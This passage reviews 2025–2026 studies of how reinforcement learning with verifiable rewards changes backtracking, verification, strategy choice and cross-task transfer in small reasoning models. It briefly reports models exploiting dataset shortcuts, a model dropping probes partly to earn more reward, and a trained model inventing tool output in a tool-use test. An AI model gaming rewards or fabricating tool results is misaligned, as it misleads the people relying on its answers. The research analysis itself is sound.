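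Hypothesis testing, which includes considering alternatives and separate cases, is much more common in thinking models but barely predicts whether an answer is right. Answers that acknowledge uncertainty are more likely to be wrong overall, but not when compared with other answers to the same problem. Models seem to express doubt mainly when a problem is hard.

Traces labelled as showing well-judged confidence were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest, but this gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the judge had seen the correct answer. A judge with that information can easily label a trace overconfident because its answer is wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that only 3.4% of lucky guesses in text-only models received the well-judged label, which suggests that it tracks the reasoning as well as the answer, although the same judge also decided which answers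 were lucky guesses.

The positive result for self-correction is harder to reconcile with the shift study, where changing approach was associated with an 8-point drop in accuracy on the same problem. Qwen3-4B's thinking version is a much stronger model and may correct itself better. The definitions also differ, since repairing a single step counts as self-correction but not as a shift. A judge given the correct answer may also be more likely to label a revision as self-correction when it leads to that answer. Running both detectors on the same traces would show how much the definitions matter.

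Thinking models also recovered from mistakes more often. When a mathematics trace contained at least one reasoning failure, thinking models still got the answer right 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. However, the failures include "lucky guess", defined as a correct answer with wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery even if the model noticed nothing wrong.

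### More backtracking in successful attempts

Training could help a model backtrack more effectively without changing how much it backtracks in total. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported this pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after reinforcement learning on physics problems whose answers a program could check. Accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind rose from 39.4% to 54.1%.

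They then counted explicit corrections, such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake", in 100 attempts at each of 80 problems. They did the same for a version trained by SFT on correct traces from a larger model, which reached 58.4%.

| Backtracks per trace | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All attempts | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Correct attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
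| Wrong attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

Woodward and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning moved backtracking towards problems the model can solve. But they grouped attempts by whether the answer was right, and training changes the mix of problems in each group. Suppose a model always backtracks 10 times on an easy problem and 30 times on a hard one, and attempts each 100 times before training and 100 times after. Before training, it gets 80 easy attempts and 10 hard ones right, so its correct attempts average 12.2 backtracks. After training, it gets 90 and 60 right, and the average rises to 18.0, even though its backtracking on each problem hasn't changed.

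In this example, the average for wrong attempts barely changes, from 26.4 to 26.0. The observed fall from 31.4 to 27.7 is therefore somewhat better evidence that the model does less fruitless backtracking. Comparing results on each problem before and after training would settle this, and 100 attempts per problem should be enough.

Much of the rise in backtracking in correct attempts comes from the attempts being longer. Their average length grew from 3,594 to 5,399 tokens, while backtracking rose only from 3.6 to 3.8 per 1,000 tokens. The SFT model backtracked least and was the most accurate on these problems, so a model can improve without backtracking more.

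### Checking after the answer has appeared

Some checks come too late to help, after the model has already reached the correct answer. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied zero RL to Qwen3-4B-Base and used a program to find the first sentence containing the correct answer in each trace. As training went on, words associated with checking became more common both before and after that point. These are keyword counts, so they can't show how many of the checks were real.

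GRPO gives every token in a successful answer the same advantage, so it credits these late checks as much as the useful ones. At the start of training, successful answers already repeated their final result slightly more often than unsuccessful answers to the same question. Training could strengthen this repetition along with the reasoning that produced the answer.

Wei and colleagues changed the training to test whether the later checking was useful. When a trace continued after reaching the correct answer, they made a copy that ended soon after that point and confirmed that the model still gave the same answer. They scored the shortened copy 1, a correct original 0 and a wrong answer −1. They also kept the training from penalising the opening that both versions shared, even though the original scored lower.

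| Model and training | Average thinking tokens | Average accuracy on five tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, no further training | 17,407 | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, ordinary GRPO | 16,739 | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, edited traces | 12,545 | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 13,609 | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO | 13,365 | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, edited traces | 10,572 | 63.9% |

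The 4-billion-parameter model used 28% fewer thinking tokens with no loss of accuracy. On a selection of competition problems, most of the tokens cut were ones that came after the answer had appeared. This is good evidence that much of the late checking did not improve the score.

The checks may still have been reasonable when the model wrote them because the model, unlike the program, had no confirmation that its answer was correct. Checking could also catch an error when the first answer is wrong. Since accuracy held up, either checks rarely corrected wrong answers or the model still checked enough to correct them.

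### Does the answer depend on the trace?

If a model has settled on its answer before it starts writing, then no behaviour in the trace can improve that answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting traces short. They stopped a trace after its first k tokens, made the model answer, and recorded the probability p_k that it gave to the answer it had reached with the full trace of T tokens. Their measure of causal importance is

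$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% from the first token onwards, CIR is 0. If the probability is 10% for the first four-fifths of the trace and 90% after that, CIR is about 0.42 (using base-2 logarithms).

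A second measure, sufficiency, is whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. GPT-4o-mini answered twice from the trace with its stated answer removed, once with the question and once without it. The trace counted as sufficient if the two answers matched.

Yu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and matrix manipulation. During RLVR, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

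They also trained the model to answer the same tasks directly, with no reasoning trace. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason finished about 5 points behind the one trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, it finished 18 points ahead. Causal importance rose on Countdown, which makes it more plausible that the verification and backtracking that researchers have found there help produce the answers.

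Strengthening the link between trace and answer didn't necessarily improve accuracy. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for causal importance or sufficiency, both measures rose while accuracy stayed about the same. On eight tasks with low scores, they used SFT on 64 or more traces from a stronger model before RLVR. This raised both measures and lifted final accuracy from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. But those traces showed the model how to do the tasks, so the accuracy gain may come from learning a better method.

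### Correct answers with invalid steps

A trace can affect the answer without being a sound argument for it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied generated word problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch to imitate valid solutions of up to 15 operations. They used no reinforcement learning, so the results show what can happen to traces in general rather than what RLVR does to them.

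On longer problems, more and more of the correct answers came with invalid traces:

| Operations needed | Correct answers out of 4,096 | Share with an invalid trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces had correct arithmetic and used no undefined names. They usually went wrong by calculating a quantity from the wrong inputs, which a reader would notice only by comparing each step with the problem. Some of the correct answers were probably luck. The problems use arithmetic modulo 23, and multiplying by zero wipes out any earlier error. Always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

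Puduppully and colleagues then deliberately damaged the training traces. In one set of experiments, they shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences. In another, they paired each problem with the solution to a different problem.

| Traces used in training | Accuracy at 15 operations | Accuracy at 23 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 98.5% | 60.1% |
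| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| From a different problem | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 17.7% |

Models trained on jumbled traces learned to write jumbled traces, none of which passed the program's check. Yet with 30% of the sentences jumbled, accuracy at 15 operations was three times as high as with no trace. The jumbled traces still contained the right names and numbers, which may be why they helped when Gandhi and colleagues' placeholder tokens didn't. Heavier jumbling reduced accuracy far more on longer problems, so valid steps mattered more as problems got longer.

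A sentence labelled as verification could therefore help the model even if the check it describes is false. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, reached a correct sum of roots after "verifying" a root that was wrong. Testing whether the model uses a check's result would require changing that result in the middle of a trace, for instance from "too high" to "too low", and seeing what the model does next.

### What backtracking can save

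Theory also suggests that backtracking should help. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) represents reasoning as a search through a network of paths. W branches lead from a fork to different endpoints, only one of which is the target. Each branch is a chain of K links, and each link consists of L parallel edges between the same two points.

A single edge joins each link to the next. After crossing a link in either direction, the model can continue along that single edge or turn back along any of L edges. If L is 5 and the model picks at random, it turns back five times out of six. Before any post-training, getting down a branch is therefore as hard for it as getting out of one.

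SFT on perfect solutions teaches the model to go forwards but not to retreat, because a shortest path never includes a retreat. On the way back from a wrong endpoint, the model still picks its moves at random and has to get past every link in the branch. RLVR also teaches it to retreat, because it runs into dead ends during training and a length penalty rewards it for leaving them quickly. Wei and Kim prove that, with W branches of K links each, the expected search time grows in proportion to W × L^K after SFT but only W × K after RLVR. For three branches of ten links and L equal to 5, these expressions give about 29 million and 30, ignoring constant factors.

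The advantage comes from training on examples of backtracking, and reinforcement learning is only one way to provide them. A base model trained by SFT on the RLVR model's traces learned to backtrack just as efficiently. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that Llama could learn Countdown well once it had imitated traces that contained backtracking.

The proof concerns search time, so it applies to accuracy only when the model has a limited number of tokens and a slow search counts as a failure. It also uses a simple model that chooses each move based only on the previous one, in a network where dead ends are obvious. A language model has to judge whether an approach has failed, and if it judges poorly, it will abandon good approaches as well as bad ones. Llama-3.1-8B did this when told to reconsider, losing 37% of its correct answers.

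## Do the behaviours survive changes to the training task?

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from problems much like the ones in training. A model that checks its work on those problems may stop when the problems change, or it may keep checking and gain nothing from it. Researchers test this by changing the problems while keeping the type of task the same. Suppose a model trains on short stories, each followed by a yes-or-no question about what a character believes. A test could then make any of these changes:

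| Change | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Unseen instances | A new story built from the same templates |
| Harder instances | A question about what one character thinks another believes |
| New answer format | A request to list every character who knows where an object is |
| New dataset for the same skill | Stories that another team wrote in a different style |

Other papers divide the changes differently. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) sorts them into changes of task, length and format, while *OMEGA* uses the term "exploratory generalization" for training on simpler problems and testing on more complex ones. Many tests change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a fall in accuracy.

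### New numbers in old problems

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, tested one of the mildest changes. They replaced the constants in AMC 2023 competition problems with variables and generated up to five versions of each problem with different numbers. They then calculated the average share of versions that a model solved and, as a stricter score, the share of problems for which it solved every version.

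| Model (7 billion parameters) | Original problems | New versions, average | New versions, all solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before reinforcement learning | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| Zeng and colleagues' trained model | 61.4% | 52.2% | 33.6% |
| Liu and colleagues' trained model | 65.6% | 54.4% | 36.8% |

Yao and colleagues recommend the stricter score and conclude from the large drops that some reinforcement-learning methods rely on superficial patterns. But this score would fall even if the choice of numbers had no effect on the model's accuracy. A model that solves each version 90% of the time will solve all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

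The average is fairer to compare with the original score. By that measure, the trained models lost 9 and 11 points, while the untrained model lost 14. Their lead over the untrained model was slightly larger on the new versions (29.5 and 31.7 points) than on the originals (24.5 and 28.7). So the gains in accuracy held when the numbers in the problems changed. The study didn't count behaviours, so it can't show whether the reasoning also stayed the same.

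### Deriving an input or guessing it

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harder instances and recorded its reasoning strategy as well as its accuracy. They gave the model an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and asked for several different inputs that would produce that output.

A small case shows the two strategies they compared. Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder on division by 5, and the output is 314. A model can derive the inputs in three steps:

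1. The first digit leaves a remainder of 3, so it is 3 or 8.
2. The second leaves a remainder of 1, so it is 1 or 6.
3. The third leaves a remainder of 4, so it is 4 or 9.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 solutions: 314, 319, 364, 369, 814, 819, 864 and 869.

The other strategy, enumeration, is to guess whole strings and run the function on each. Eight of the 1,000 three-digit strings are solutions, so a random guess is right 0.8% of the time. Even a model that never repeated a guess would need about 111 guesses on average to find one solution, and 222 to find two. Each extra digit adds one step to the derivation but makes a random guess one-fifth as likely to succeed, so for a six-digit output one string in 15,625 is a solution.

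Pang and Wang trained the model with GRPO on 18 functions, which were mostly more complicated than this one. The outputs had four to six digits, and each problem asked for two inputs. The easiest test kept those settings but used six new functions. They call this test in-distribution because the new functions use the same kinds of operation as the old ones, and they deliberately made it fairly easy. The other four test sets were harder:

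| Test set | Change from training |
| --- | --- |
| More Answers | Asks for three to six inputs |
| Longer Outputs | Outputs have six to ten digits |
| Longer Outputs and More Answers | Both of these changes |
| Length Change | New functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length |

On the in-distribution test, the model scored about 91% and used derivation in 85% of its traces. Accuracy stayed above 80% on More Answers. On the other three sets, the model used derivation in fewer than half of its traces, and its accuracy on Length Change was only 6%. In most of the failures, it kept guessing strings until it reached the 8,192-token limit.

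A judge model labelled the strategy in each trace, counting it as derivation if most of the digits were worked out from equations. Its labels matched human ones on 96 of 100 traces, so the fall in derivation is much too large for labelling errors to explain.

The cause of the fall on Length Change is less clear, because the task changes more than length. All six of its functions use remainders on division by 5, which none of the training functions seem to use. The paper's example prompt also has a nine-digit output and asks for three inputs.

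### Why the model still guessed

Pang and Wang explain the advantage of derivation in terms of information. Finding one of 8 solutions among 1,000 strings takes log₂(1,000/8) = 7.0 bits. Each derivation step narrows ten possible digits to two, which provides log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, so three steps provide all 7. A wrong guess provides almost no information because it rules out only one string.

They also prove that rewarding only the final answer can favour the more informative steps. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but averaged over large groups of responses, the update credits each token according to how much it changes the probability of success.

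But this pressure comes only from the training problems, and guessing sometimes works on short ones. On the in-distribution test, the model was about 91% accurate but derived its answer only 85% of the time, so traces that relied on guessing must have contributed at least 6 percentage points of that accuracy. If the training problems were similar, guessing kept earning some reward, and there was little pressure on the model to stop until it trained on problems where guessing fails.

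Pang and Wang therefore replaced half of the training problems with ones that have exactly one solution. Guessing is far less likely to work on these, since a five-digit problem has one right answer among 100,000 strings. They trained each version of the model three times. The results on Length Change were:

| Run | Accuracy, original training | Accuracy, mixed training | Derivation, original training | Derivation, mixed training |
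| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 6.0% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 91.6% |
| Second | 5.7% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 95.1% |
| Third | 4.1% | 18.3% | 50.8% | 93.2% |

Training on single-answer problems restored derivation in all three runs, even though these problems are less like the test problems, which ask for several answers. Accuracy recovered much less. The model now chose a sensible strategy nearly every time but got most of the answers wrong.

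The change of strategy also can't explain the whole gain in accuracy. In the main run, derivation became 1.9 times as common. If the model had carried out derivations no better than before, its accuracy would have risen from 6% to about 11%. It rose to 25%, so the model probably also became better at carrying them out. Many of the single-answer functions add a fixed amount to each digit and wrap round after 9, so undoing them gives practice in the remainder arithmetic that Length Change requires.

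To check whether greater variety was responsible, Pang and Wang added a second set of many-answer functions to the original training, but this didn't restore derivation. Two other experiments are better evidence that the pressure against guessing matters, because they added no new functions. One cut the token limit to about 5,000, and the other ruled out certain digits in each problem. Both made derivation more common on the harder sets, though mixed training remained the most accurate overall.

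More derivation doesn't always improve accuracy, either. When single-answer problems made up three-quarters of the training set, the model derived most often but was less accurate than with an even mixture. Pang and Wang read its answers to 128 problems on which models trained with different mixtures disagreed. The model made execution errors in 33% of these answers, compared with 24% for the even mixture, and sometimes gave fewer answers than the problem required.

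These results all come from one starting model. Pang and Wang considered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct too weak for the experiment because it reached only 27.1% on the in-distribution test after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct too strong because it reached 97.8% within 20 steps. It is therefore not yet known how common this collapse is.

### Hard problems that were part of training

In another study, the better strategy became more common on hard problems. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models for probabilities in networks of ten yes-or-no variables. To answer, a model usually has to sum over the possible values of the variables that the question doesn't mention. It can write a single sum, which has 64 terms if there are six such variables, or remove one or two variables at a time.

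After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct removed variables step by step more often, with the largest increase on the questions with the most variables. Lu and colleagues suggest that the reward discouraged long sums because they gave the model more chances to make a mistake.

Their hard questions were new to the model, but the training set covered the same range of difficulty. Training on hard problems penalises a strategy that works only on easy ones, which is probably the main reason for the contrast with Pang and Wang, whose training problems never had more than six digits.

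Including hard problems didn't help the 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, it attempted the calculations and usually got them wrong. Afterwards, it mostly stated a probability without calculating. Its calculations had rarely earned a reward, so training did little to reinforce them.

### When harder questions become easier

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested three of the four kinds of change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three theory-of-mind datasets, separately and in every combination, with a reward for correct answers and a small one for format.

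One of the datasets, Hi-ToM, has questions of different orders. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks the beans are. A second-order question asks where Ben thinks Anna thinks they are, and a fourth-order question involves four characters. The table shows accuracy after training on different orders:

| Orders used in training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
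| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

In the last row, the model scored 94.2% on fourth-order questions without having trained on any, but only 73.3% on first-order ones. This probably isn't good generalisation. A model that worked through nested beliefs should find fourth-order questions harder, because it has more beliefs to get right. If it needed four steps and got each one right 73.3% of the time, it would answer only about 29% of fourth-order questions correctly.

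Accuracy on first-order questions fell from 65.8% to 35.0% after training on fourth-order questions alone. This is even stronger evidence of a shortcut, because anyone who can work out what Ben thinks Anna thinks should also be able to work out what Anna thinks.

Zhong and colleagues later found a simple rule that correctly answers 99% of third- and fourth-order Hi-ToM questions. The answer is wherever the object was when the first character named in the question left, regardless of the other characters. Sarangi and Salam's model probably learned something different, because a model that followed this rule wouldn't have dropped to 35.0% on first-order questions. The rule is close to correct reasoning on those questions, since a character who has left normally believes that the object is still where it was.

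Another candidate is a preference for the object's early locations in the story. If characters leave one at a time, the last moment that four of them all saw tends to come earlier than the last moment that any one of them saw, so this preference would help more at higher orders. Neither paper tests this.

### New formats and new datasets

The gains in Sarangi and Salam's experiments didn't carry over to a new answer format. The FANToM dataset contains conversations that characters join and leave. Training on its yes-or-no questions raised the model's accuracy on them from 27.0% to 91.5%. On questions that asked for a list of the characters who knew something, the trained model scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

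The format may not be the only reason. The untrained model scored 27.0%, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so much of the rise could have come from reversing a wrong default answer, which would not help with writing a list.

Training also made little difference on OpenToM, a dataset absent from training. The seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. With more training, accuracy kept rising on the training datasets but stayed roughly level on the others.

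Zhong and colleagues argue that the training data caused this failure. They found shortcuts in all three datasets that Sarangi and Salam used. In ExploreToM, for example, two rules together reach 87% accuracy. One picks the only room that the story mentions or emphasises, and the other picks the last container. Sarangi and Salam's model reached 85.1% after training on ExploreToM alone, though on a different selection of questions.

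Both teams found that training on ExploreToM lowered accuracy on Hi-ToM, from 44.4% to 37.1% for Sarangi and Salam and from 43.6% to 35.3% for Zhong and colleagues. A judge model also rated the traces lower after this training than before.

Zhong and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on datasets in which they had found no shortcuts:

| Change | Before training, changed test | After training, familiar test | After training, changed test |
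| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First- to second-order questions, OpenToM | 45.7% | 95.0% | 74.3% |
| First- to second-order questions, ToMATO | 62.2% | 89.3% | 84.8% |
| Apartments to other settings, MMToM | 47.8% | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| OpenToM to another dataset, ToMATO | 67.5% | 89.1% | 70.4% |
| OpenToM to another dataset, ExploreToM | 62.0% | 89.1% | 71.0% |

These models coped well with new settings, such as a medieval castle or outer space. After training only on first-order questions, they also did much better on second-order ones than they had before training, and here accuracy fell as the questions got harder, as expected.

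Zhong and colleagues also changed a word or two in OpenToM stories so that the correct answer changed, for instance by replacing "like" with "dislike". On the changed stories, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 81.2% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, and from 83.1% to 66.0% for the model trained with SFT on the answers alone. The reinforcement-learning model must have used the changed words in most cases, which is more direct evidence of attention to the story than a high score on the original questions.

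The evidence for transfer to a new dataset is much weaker. Training on OpenToM raised accuracy on ToMATO by 2.9 points, whereas training on ToMATO itself brought the model to 90.0%. The gain on ExploreToM was larger, at 9 points, but that dataset has known shortcuts, so it is a poor test of whether a skill has transferred.

These studies measured accuracy far more thoroughly than behaviour. Correct answers are a particularly poor guide to reasoning on theory-of-mind tasks, where the smallest models trained to write rules often answered correctly even though their reasoning left out who saw what.

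### A new habit without better answers

In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tracked how a 4-billion-parameter model used its tools. The model saw ten facts about an AI agent's request and whether a security policy allowed or blocked it. It had to find a set of those facts that forced the decision and included no unnecessary ones. If the policy blocked an email, for example, the answer might be the tool, the destination and the presence of credentials.

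The model never saw the policy. It had up to 30 turns in which it could submit an altered request to see the decision (a probe) or ask whether a particular set of facts was sufficient (a check). A simple method that needs exactly ten checks is to remove each fact in turn and put it back if the remaining set is no longer sufficient.

Qwen3-4B first learned the task by imitating 148 traces from larger models, and then had 25 steps of reinforcement learning. On 64 new requests to the same policy, the results were:

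| | Exactly right | Probes per request | Checks per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.1% | 3.5 | 25.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 0 | 30.0 |

The 3-point gain is a difference of two requests, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 80% of the time (p = 0.80). The model's way of working changed completely, but it used three times as many checks as the simple method and still got 44% of the requests wrong.

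A model that changed strategy could earn slightly more reward just by giving up probes, because the reward formula subtracts 0.005 for each probe and nothing for a check. In a second run, which began from a separately trained copy of the starting model, the model also stopped exploring, but its accuracy fell to 6%.

The habit survived a change of policy. On each of 48 requests to three policies it had never encountered, the model from the first run again made 30 checks and no probes. A study that counted only checks would have found that the behaviour generalised perfectly, but accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% before reinforcement learning, again a difference of two requests.

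The paper's most striking transfer failure came from a version of Qwen3-4B trained to imitate 2,000 traces of the ten-check method, without any reinforcement learning. It was exactly right on 92% of requests under the original policy but only 48% under the three new policies. Under the new policies, its answers were still sufficient 94% of the time, but they often included unnecessary facts. This shows that a small model can copy a procedure without adapting it to a new case, but it isn't evidence about what reinforcement learning does.

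### Why high training accuracy is a poor guide

Small models seem to keep what they have learned when only the numbers, names or setting change. On harder problems, they are more likely to keep a good strategy if bad strategies failed on the training problems. There is little evidence so far that the gains survive a new answer format or dataset, though almost all the tests of this have been on theory of mind and concern accuracy.

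High training accuracy doesn't show which method a model has learned, because very different methods can earn the same reward. Pang and Wang's two models both scored about 91–92% on the in-distribution test, but one scored 6% on Length Change and the other 25%. Once a model answers nearly everything correctly, even by a poor method, GRPO also provides little further training signal, because few groups contain both right and wrong answers.

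A better test uses problems on which the competing methods give different results. Derivation and guessing give different results when the outputs are longer. For Hi-ToM, researchers could write fourth-order stories in which the right answer is a location the object reaches late in the story. A model that tends to answer with early locations would get these wrong.

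## Do the gains carry over to other subjects?

Researchers can also train a model on one subject, such as mathematics, and test it on another, such as programming, science or planning. If training on mathematics teaches the model to check its work, and checking helps in every subject, its scores should rise in subjects it never practised.

In most studies, researchers train a model on one subject with RLVR and test it on several others. They compare its scores with those of the same model before RLVR to see whether training changed them. They also compare it with a version trained on the same subject with SFT to see whether the change depends on reinforcement learning, since any extra mathematical training might help with science questions that involve calculation.

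This design usually measures only accuracy, so it can show that a gain carried over but not that a behaviour did. A model might do better at science after mathematical training because it checks its work more, because it now puts its answers where the grader looks for them, or because it finishes within the token limit. *CEDAR-GRPO* is a rare exception because it counted behaviours on ten held-out test sets. Some "out-of-distribution" tests also cover nearly the same subject as the training data. *Med-RLVR*, for example, gained 8 points on a second set of health questions.

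### Two encouraging results from 2025

*Logic-RL* (2025) trained a model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. A solver can try both cases:

1. If Zoey is a knight, her statement is true and Oliver is a knave. Both halves of Oliver's statement are then false, which makes the "if and only if" true. But a knave can't say anything true, so this case fails.
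2. If Zoey is a knave, her statement is false and Oliver is a knight. Oliver's statement is then true, as it should be, so this is the solution.

The model was trained on puzzles and rewarded only for the answer and its format, yet it also improved at competition mathematics. This is plausible because the puzzles give practice in enumeration and verification, which are also useful in mathematics. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence of gains in more distant subjects such as medicine. Scores on standard mathematics tests are also harder to interpret for Qwen models, because their pretraining data may include the test problems.

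*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects. In its controlled experiments, gains from reinforcement learning transferred more broadly than gains from supervised fine-tuning, and the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their existing abilities.

### The same training, opposite results

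In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 48,000 of Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems to train two models with GRPO. Both models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, are above the small range. On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. The table shows a selection:

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base, before and after | Gemma-3-12B-IT, before and after |
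| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| Programming (CodeContests) | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
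| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

The contrast comes partly from the models' starting points. Gemma had already been through instruction training and Qwen hadn't, so Qwen had more basic skills left to learn. On ACPBench, their scores moved in opposite directions but ended up almost equal. Gemma also gained only 2 points on MATH-500, compared with Qwen's 12, so it had less improvement to carry over.

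These results support Huan and colleagues' comparison with SFT but weaken any general claim that mathematical training improves performance in other subjects. Outside mathematics, reinforcement learning lowered Qwen's score on six of the 14 tests and Gemma's on ten. SFT lowered Qwen's on ten and Gemma's on all 14, often by much more.

The SFT results may also exaggerate how much the models forgot. Both fine-tuned models scored 0.0% on a science test that allowed 4,096 tokens per answer, which looks more like a failure to give a usable answer than a loss of all scientific knowledge. SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher than reinforcement learning did, so the training method wasn't the only difference.

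Mathematical training can raise a model's score in another subject even when the model writes out no reasoning. Qwen gained 13.5 points on MC-TACO, which Cheng and colleagues scored by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the supplied answers, without asking it to write anything.

Habits from training can also cause errors. One ToolUse question called for five facts about axolotls. The untrained Qwen model made a single correct request to the tool. The trained model made the same request, but then prompted for the tool's output, invented further interaction and repeated the request, so the grader marked its answer wrong.

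### Why the same training can help or hurt

Cheng and colleagues explain such results with a simplified model that first chooses a reasoning strategy z and then carries it out. They prove that a change of preference on the training problems carries over to a new problem according to how similar the model's representations of the problems are. For a single training problem, the rule is

$$P_{\text{after}}(z \mid \text{new}) \propto P_{\text{before}}(z \mid \text{new}) \times \left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(z \mid \text{training})}{P_{\text{before}}(z \mid \text{training})}\right]^{c}$$

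where c measures the similarity. Suppose a model starts out deriving answers 20% of the time and searching for them 80% of the time, on both problems. Training reverses these shares on the training problem, which makes derivation four times as likely there and search a quarter as likely. If c is 0.5, the new problem gets the square roots of these factors, 2 and ½, and the two strategies become equally likely.

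The chance of choosing the right strategy has risen from 20% to 50% for new problems that require derivation, and fallen from 80% to 50% for those that require search. A model's performance in another subject could therefore improve or get worse without any change in how well it carries out either strategy. But without measurements of c in real models, the theory can fit almost any pattern of gains and losses.

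### Which subject transfers best?

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained separate versions of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and SQL database queries, then tested each version on the other three subjects. The trained model beat the untrained one in nine of the 12 pairs of training and test subjects. Training on mathematics helped most, raising scores on all three other subjects, including a gain of 25.9 points on general knowledge. Training on SQL lowered the mathematics score by 4.0 points, the worst result of the 12.

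These figures aren't ordinary differences in accuracy. The paper's main aim is to prove guarantees about trained models, so it compares the untrained model's accuracy with a lower limit on the trained model's accuracy. The limit is the measured accuracy minus

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

for m test problems, n answers to each, and a probability δ that the guarantee fails. With 4,096 problems, 64 answers and a δ of 0.05, the deduction is 2.4 points. Measured accuracy for the SQL-to-mathematics pair therefore probably fell by only about 1.6 points. Even that could be a side effect of compression, because Zhu and colleagues tested compact copies of the trained models, in which just 3,984 adjustable numbers held everything learned in training.

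Much of the 25.9-point gain may come from formatting. The graders for mathematics and general knowledge both looked for a boxed final answer, so a model that learned to box its answers in mathematics would score higher on general knowledge even if its reasoning stayed the same. SQL answers went inside a different tag, and training on another subject never raised the lower limit for SQL above 13%.

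Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about mathematics. They compared six training subjects on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 1,000 problems from each subject. Training on questions about tables raised accuracy on "simulation" (predicting a program's input or output without running it) by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. Mathematics was among the least transferable subjects overall.

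Formatting probably doesn't explain that difference, because the table and mathematics questions both asked for boxed answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that base models have already seen so much mathematics that further training improves a specialised skill. Table questions may also give more relevant practice, since the model has to find and track several values, as it does when following a program. But the study didn't count behaviours, so this is a guess.

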